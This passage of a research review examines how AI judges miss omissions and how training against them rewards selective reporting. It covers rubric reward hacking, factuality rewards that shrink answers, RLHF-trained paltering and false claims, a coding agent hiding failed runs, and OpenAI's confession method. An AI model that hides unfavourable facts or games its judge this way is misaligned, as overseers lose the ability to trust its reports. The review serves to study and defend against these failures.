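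The thresholds did not carry over to real notes when Fox and colleagues ran the judges on the notes from commercial scribes described earlier. Discriminability is again calculated from the two rates.

| Judge | Omissions detected | False alarms | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 29.9% | 9.8% | 0.77 |
| Pipeline, original rule | 51.7% | 22.4% | 0.80 |
| Evolved prompt, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 |
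| Evolved prompt, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 1.16 |

The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts to be absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each constructed note. The evolved prompt scored only 55.8 per cent of the real notes without a confirmed fault at 10. Some of those notes probably have omissions that nobody confirmed, so the false-alarm rates are likely too high.

The evolved prompt's main problem on real notes was its threshold. Its discriminability was about the same as on the constructed notes, and a stricter threshold made it usable again. The pipeline's discriminability fell from 1.24 to 0.80, hardly better than the ordinary judge's. Fox and colleagues did not adjust the pipeline's rule for real notes, so no setting has been shown to keep its false alarms below 10 per cent there. Its flags were still informative. It flagged 45 notes that had a confirmed omission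 and named that omission in 34 of them, according to a program that compared the wording.

An engineer who uses either method therefore needs a set of checked outputs from the system in question. For the coding agent, these are reports that the engineer has compared with the full record, including some reports that omit nothing.

### Cheaper checks in MixTalk

Mahmud and colleagues tried to improve a receiver in MixTalk, the game with costly claims and costly checks, by changing only its prompt. Unlike the clinical judges, who had the transcript, MixTalk receivers had to form beliefs about attributes that they often could not see.

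Mahmud and colleagues identified the receiver with the highest payoff in each game already played. They kept only the games in which the sender had also done well, so that the examples would come from play against strong opponents. They calculated how often the successful receivers had checked a claim about each attribute and how much they had spent on checks, and added these figures to the prompt of Grok 4.1 Fast, together with a spending limit 25 per cent above the average. They chose Grok because it estimated attributes well but spent too much on checking them.

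In the games with 24 attributes, Grok's payoff rose by 6.5 per cent and its spending on checks fell by 18.7 per cent. In those with 12, its payoff rose by 0.8 per cent and its spending on checks fell by 3.1 per cent. Mahmud and colleagues attribute the higher payoffs mainly to the lower spending. The added text did not cover how to interpret a claim or an omission.

The method reduced Grok's spending on checks but did not make it better at detecting a sender's deception, and the figures suggest that its estimates even became slightly worse. A receiver's payoff in MixTalk is its accuracy minus the cost of its checks. In the larger games Grok originally had a payoff of 0.50 and spent 0.27 on checks, so it saved about 0.05, but its payoff rose by only about 0.03. The difference implies a small loss of accuracy, although Mahmud and colleagues do not report one.

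### Remedies for credulity

MixTalk does not show whether telling a judge what the sender wants makes it less naive, because Mahmud and colleagues gave every receiver the sender's objectives and ran no version without them. Even with this information, the receivers marked omitted attributes down only slightly, so it is evidently not enough by itself. For image-reading judges, the warning that an explanation may be persuasive had almost no effect on average. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and others which found that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. These models may only be stricter, because a judge that nobody can persuade will also reject good arguments.

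Asking a judge what a complete report would contain is asking it for a fact list, and the list's value depends on its source. In the clinical study, the lists came from the transcript. DeLucia and colleagues' judges had a checklist for each medical question but no source document, and they were still close to chance on answers that clinicians had assessed.

The experiments on repeated sources come closest to testing whether it helps to tell a judge how its evidence was selected. The models Shao and colleagues tested adjusted too little when told how dependent the reports were. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, a note about a shared source made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true and false claims alike. Neither experiment involved hidden evidence, so the experiment proposed earlier, with five logs and four selection rules, would be a more direct test.

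Requiring evidence or reasoning before the verdict has had mixed results. Listing the evidence first helped three of Xu's four judges with mixed evidence, although at least one of them improved partly because it called claims conflicting more often, including clear-cut ones. Cai and colleagues had six open-source judges reason step by step before rating an answer. When the answer came with no explanation, reasoning raised the average rating of wrong answers from 55.5 to 61.9 per cent of the maximum and that of correct answers from 68.5 to 74.6 per cent, so the gap stayed at about 13 points. Adding a plain explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points with reasoning, compared with 14.1 without it, mainly because the ratings started higher.

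Training a judge to find omissions would help more than any prompt. Singhal and colleagues trained a small model to find deleted sentences, but every deletion in their task counted as an error, so the training did not teach the model which ones matter. Fox and colleagues' pairs of complete and incomplete notes, with a grade for each missing fact, would suit this purpose better. Of the 21 candidate prompts in their first search, every one that detected at least 30 per cent of the omissions, weighted by severity, also flagged at least five of the 22 clean notes. Training that rewards a judge only for finding omissions would also push it towards flagging complete outputs, so the training data would need to include some of these. Some would have to be short, or the judge might learn to fail any report of five runs, whether those were the only runs or fifteen others were left out.

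## What training against a judge rewards

Developers often use a judge's verdicts to change the system it judges. They train a model to raise the judge's score, keep the best-scoring of several drafts, or send the judge's complaints back to the model for revision. If the judge overlooks omissions, the system can get better verdicts by leaving some things out.

### The price of leaving something out

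Suppose a judge flags a wrong statement half the time and an omission 8 per cent of the time, and a model writes so as to get as few flags as possible. One of its facts has a probability p of being wrong. Including the fact brings 0.5p flags on average, and leaving it out brings 0.08. Leaving it out is better when

0.5p > 0.08, or p > 0.16

The model therefore drops any fact with more than a 16 per cent chance of being wrong. That includes facts with an 80 per cent chance of being true, which a doctor reading a clinical note might well want to see, marked as uncertain.

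These figures are illustrative. The 8 per cent is close to what the best ordinary judge achieved in the clinical study by Fox and colleagues, and the 50 per cent is a round number. The calculation ignores false alarms. If the judge flagged 6 per cent of outputs that had neither fault, an omission would raise the risk of a flag by only 2 percentage points and a wrong statement would raise it by 44, so the threshold would fall to about 4.5 per cent. A judge that improves at catching wrong statements but not omissions can also make the problem worse. If it flags 80 per cent of wrong statements but still only 8 per cent of omissions, the original threshold falls from 16 to 10 per cent.

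The coding agent's fifteen failed runs are certain, so the risk of error gives the agent no reason to hide them. But a judge that reads about them will probably reject the repair. Let u be the loss of approval that a fact causes when the judge reads it, and w the credit that a rubric gives for including it, both measured in flags. If the judge flags errors at rate e and omissions at rate o, including a fact pays when

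p < (o + w − u) / e

The table applies this to four facts, with e = 0.5 and o = 0.08.

| The fact | w | u | Worth including if its chance of being wrong is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the rubric | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| In the rubric | 0.3 | 0 | 76% |
| Not in the rubric, and unfavourable | 0 | 0.1 | Never |
| In the rubric, and unfavourable | 0.3 | 0.1 | 56% |

The agent gains by hiding an unfavourable fact outside the rubric, even if the fact is certainly true and admitting it would lower approval by only 10 points. If admitting the fifteen failures lowers approval by 90 points, the agent would gain by reporting them only if the rubric had an item on failed runs worth more than 0.82 flags.

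Without the credit w, the formula favours short, cautious outputs. Two things counteract this: some judges score longer answers higher, although recent tests found this bias to be small, and many rubrics give credit for each item on a list. Training against such a rubric rewards a model for covering every listed item, even with doubtful content, and for dropping unlisted facts that are uncertain or unwelcome. The resulting output can be long and look thorough, but it will probably show *selective completeness*, covering whatever earns credit and omitting other things the reader needed.

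### Training on factuality scores

Factuality scoring splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against search results. The answer's precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Longer answers tend to have lower precision. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the precision of generated biographies fell from about 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 90.5 per cent at around 500. A model rewarded only for precision can therefore increase its reward by writing less.

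In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with several rewards to find one that avoids this. The table gives averages over six test sets. The last column shows how each model's answers compared with the untrained model's, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
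|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 under Chen and colleagues' precision reward, although they write that a model trained only for factuality learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. The form of the reward probably explains the increase. They divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, to avoid dividing by zero, and this formula favours detail. An answer with one true claim scores 1/2 and an answer with fifty scores 50/51, whereas actual precision would be 1 in both cases.

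The answers became less relevant. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer contained hardly anything about Wildes himself. This looks like selective completeness, but omission is an inference here because the study counted supported claims and did not check which relevant facts were missing.

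In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' method and four others, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They trained the same 8B model with each method, and none substantially improved it. Their run of Chen and colleagues' method used a tenth of the published training steps. In the method's original setting, it raised precision on biographies from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent and lowered the number of supported claims from 12.1 to 10.9. Of this model's biographies, 36 per cent contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. However, these claims appeared in 36 to 46 per cent of biographies for every method that produced long answers, so this reward cannot be the only cause.

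Another of the five methods, FAITH, shows content loss directly. In the reproduction, Amatya and colleagues counted an average of 0.6 claims in its biographies, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model, yet its precision was the highest of all. The method trains on short answers to factual questions and accepts any reply that appears within the correct answer. A single word can therefore be enough, which pushed the model towards one-word replies.

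The same kind of calculation applies to the reward in a third method, KnowRL. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer earns 1. If p is the chance of a wrong answer, answering earns 2(1 − p) − p on average, which exceeds 1 only if p is below one third. A model should therefore usually decline hard questions. Amatya and colleagues' runs collapsed into refusals whenever they used the published learning rate or skipped an initial stage of supervised training. The model that KnowRL's developers released declines most questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its score still rose from 2.00 to 5.71, because the scoring excludes questions that the model declined.

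### Training on rubrics

In rubric-based training, a model's reward is the weighted share of the criteria that its response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses on the same criteria but did not affect the training.

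Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria the training judge had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not grow.

Many of these errors were credits for missing content. GPT-5.4 described why the training judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions:

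- In 36.0 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- In 34.6 per cent, the response never stated the required point, or left out the reason or qualifier that the criterion called for.
- In 29.4 per cent, the judge accepted something related to the point in place of the point itself.

About 71 per cent of the wrong credits therefore went to responses that lacked part or all of what the criterion required. For example, if a criterion asked the coding agent for the numbers of runs and failures, a judge making this error might give full credit for "the tests ran twenty times". This is the most direct evidence that training can exploit a judge's failure to notice missing content, although models made all of these assessments. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the other judge, but the mix of errors hardly differed between them or changed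 during training.

A second problem remained even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 per cent rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something undesirable. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric. When it judged the answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the scores given without the rubric changed as follows:

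| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Responses also grew to 2.8 times their original length. Completeness was the only quality in the table that improved, which at face value is evidence against the idea that training against a judge produces omissions. The result fits the first half of selective completeness, that the model covers whatever earns credit. The second half, that unlisted facts disappear, remains untested because the panel judged completeness overall, and judges tend to overlook individual missing facts.

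Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed a similar decline when they trained Qwen3 models against GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on separate test sets. On scientific questions, Claude's grade for the 8B model peaked after about 200 steps and then fell by 21.5 points, while the training judge's grade kept rising. Late in training, the model's answers all ran to the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which gave them the outline of a complete response without much of the content.

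### Training for people's approval

Models can also learn to exploit human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. It found that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, correctness rose but human approval increased only slightly or fell. These comparisons measured correctness and approval, so any role for omission has to be inferred.

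In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured *paltering*, which is closer to omission. Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. Paltering rose by 57.8 per cent in a simulated shop where the assistant could see the products' features but the user saw only the prices, and by 7.9 per cent in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. It also became more harmful. In a regression on users' purchases, the loss of value associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unverified claims barely changed.

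However, the training did not make the assistant prefer omission to falsehood. When a product lacked the feature the user wanted, Llama 3 8B falsely claimed that it had the feature 11.8 per cent of the time before training and 67.9 per cent afterwards. This is consistent with the formula, because users who see only prices cannot catch a false claim, so e is low and leaving facts out has no advantage over inventing them. Omission becomes the safer choice when the judge catches errors much more often than gaps.

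The labels are also uncertain. OpenAI's o3-mini identified the paltering, and its labels matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but the raters agreed only weakly with one another. They were judging whether a text was misleading, which is harder than checking whether a particular fact is missing.

### Choosing drafts and revising them

A developer can reproduce the same incentive without training by generating several drafts and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Suppose one in ten of the coding agent's drafts omits the failures, and the judge always scores such a draft highest. The chance that at least one of ten drafts omits them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Picking the best-scoring draft therefore raises the share of reports that hide failures from 10 to 65 per cent, although the agent itself hasn't changed.

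Chen and colleagues used this kind of selection to prepare their training data. The model wrote ten answers to each question, and they kept the one with the highest precision. After training on these answers, the model's precision rose by 10.9 points, but its supported claims fell by about a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. This is the clearest case in their study of a precision measure reducing detail. They changed the format of the answers at the same stage, so the selection may not account for the whole loss. Again, we can't tell from the counts which true claims disappeared.

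Khan and colleagues used the same kind of selection in their debate experiments when a lone advocate submitted the most persuasive of several arguments. Selective quotation may have contributed to the judges' lower accuracy, but the researchers did not measure its effect separately.

In a revision loop, the model revises its report in response to the judge's complaints. If the judge overlooks an omission, no complaint prompts the model to add the missing fact, and the model can resolve a complaint about a doubtful statement by deleting the statement. Repeated revision could therefore shorten a report to the claims that nobody disputes. False complaints caused most of the damage in Kumar and colleagues' revision experiment, which did not measure how many facts a model drops over successive revisions.

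### Rewarding the missing facts

The obvious remedy is to reward recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes, but it is hard to decide which facts are relevant. Some factuality scores avoid this decision by dividing the number of supported claims by a fixed number K, such as the median number of claims in an answer, and capping the result at 1. If K is 20, a biography with twenty true but trivial claims gets a recall score of 1 even if it leaves out its subject's criminal conviction. The choice of K is also fairly arbitrary. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models used to calculate K changed the combined score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

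Checking an answer against a reference list of facts comes closer to what a reader needs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) defines recall as how far an answer covers the important facts in documents retrieved for the question. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea in training, using a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question and a penalty for excessive length. In the formula, the checklist gives each listed fact a positive w, and the length penalty reduces the reward for padding. Neither method can account for facts missing from its retrieved documents or checklist.

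A developer could also raise o, the rate at which the judge flags omissions. Fox and colleagues conclude that added and missing content need separate detectors, and they cite CARE, a 2026 system for clinical notes that also separates the two. A detector that caught a quarter of omissions would raise the threshold in the first example from 16 to 50 per cent. But Fox and colleagues tested their detector only on finished notes, and a model trained against it might learn to make omissions that the detector misses.

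### Hidden and changing rubrics

If a model cannot predict which facts the rubric lists, training encourages it to include every fact that might be listed. Suppose a listed fact is worth 0.3 flags and each important fact has an even chance of being listed. Then a fact's worth, w, averages 0.15 flags, and including the fact raises the expected reward if its chance of being wrong is below 46 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for a fact that is certainly not listed.

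Hiding the rubric has not been enough. Mahmoud and colleagues used a different rubric for each question and never showed it to the model during training, yet the model still learned to exploit the judge. Yang and colleagues point out that many criteria, such as "well-organized", are generic and recur across prompts. A model can learn to satisfy these without seeing the rubric.

Hiding the rubrics affected what the model left out. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the prompt, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 out of 1, a higher score than any of the trained medical models got without seeing them. The untrained model could evidently supply much of the missing content and mainly lacked the grading criteria. Telling a model what a complete report must contain may therefore be easier than training it to guess.

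Yang and colleagues' remedy is to remove a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing in steps that omit it. The table shows Claude's average grade for the 8B model late in training.

| Test set | Full rubric at every step | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medical (HealthBench-Hard) | 28.2% | 30.1% |
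| Scientific (ResearchQA) | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On scientific questions the grade still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The 8B model also met more of the criteria about limitations (64.8 per cent, up from 52.4), which an overconfident answer might easily fail to meet. The 4B model showed no such gain (51.0 against 50.5 per cent), and each setting had only one training run.

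Near-duplicate criteria weaken random dropping. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears completely in only a quarter of the steps. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to half, and gave better results on both test sets at every model size. *RubricArmor* (2026) complements this by repairing defects in the rubric before training begins. Random dropping alone cannot protect a fact that was never in the rubric, because its w is zero at every step.

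### Rewarding admissions

None of these remedies removes u, the penalty for reporting bad news, so the coding agent still loses approval when it mentions the failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that rewards honesty separately from the answer. After answering, the model writes a *confession*, which lists what a good answer should have done and states whether the answer did each of those things. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the reward for the original answer stays the same whatever the model admits. The coding agent could therefore report the fifteen failures in its confession without losing any reward for its original answer.

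But a model could deceive the confession judge too. Barak and colleagues reply that an honest confession is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the judge that grades it, so tricking that judge is the better strategy for the task. If a false confession also succeeds half the time, an honest one is still the better strategy as long as the confession judge accepts it more than half the time. This should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to the trick it used and the confession judge has only that to check.

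In one experiment, a deliberately weak judge scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, and the judge got worse at detecting failures during training. With the same judge, the confessions' accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

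The argument works best for what the model admits. A judge can easily confirm an admitted trick, but it still has trouble noticing a failure that the confession leaves out. Listing the objectives one by one helps, since the model has to give an answer for each. If the list includes "report all test runs", the agent has to lie to hide the failures, but without that item the confession can be honest and still omit them. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and reveal nothing about those they did not know to ask.

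Models also confessed less reliably when they failed through confusion. An agent that misreads the specification and writes tests to match its misreading cannot confess the mistake, because it has not detected it. In several other tests, training made models more likely to admit that bad behaviour had caused them to miss an objective, but admissions appeared to decline in one test, on deliberate underperformance. The published results cover various kinds of misbehaviour and do not report omissions separately.

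### Learning a blind spot without intent

A model can learn to report selectively without planning to. The rubric studies used an algorithm that samples sixteen responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely in future. If a few reports happen to omit the failures and score slightly higher, the model will write more reports like them. A judge's random errors help honest reports as often as misleading ones and largely cancel out over many steps, but a blind spot favours the same kind of report every time, so its effect accumulates. A very consistent judge with a blind spot can therefore reinforce misleading reports more effectively than an erratic one.

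In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed how a model learns to exploit a judge's preferences by giving the judge known ones. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the preference in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers. In the runs on following instructions, the model began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116, but the bonus for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, only at step 478.

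All of these preferences rewarded the presence of a feature, so the experiment does not show how quickly a model would learn to leave something out. It could learn this quickly, because a report that mentions no failures is easy to write and is also what an agent honestly writes when its repair works. Training would therefore correctly reward such reports from the start, before the agent began to write them about bad repairs.

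None of the studies has trained a model against a judge deliberately made to miss omissions, then recorded which facts the model stops reporting. That experiment would test selective completeness directly, particularly if the judge's rubric listed only half the important facts in each case.

Automated oversight is difficult because the judge's scores can keep rising while the model gets worse in ways the judge cannot detect. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. It measures how closely the model's ordinary responses resemble those it writes with the rubric in its prompt, and it stopped improving at about the time the panel's scores peaked. But this signal also depends on the rubric, so it cannot reveal the loss of a fact that the rubric never mentioned. An engineer training the coding agent would need to hold some tasks out of training, keep a complete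 record of the failed runs on them, and count how many of those failures the agent's reports mention. If that number falls while the judge's score rises, the agent is learning to leave failures out, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive.
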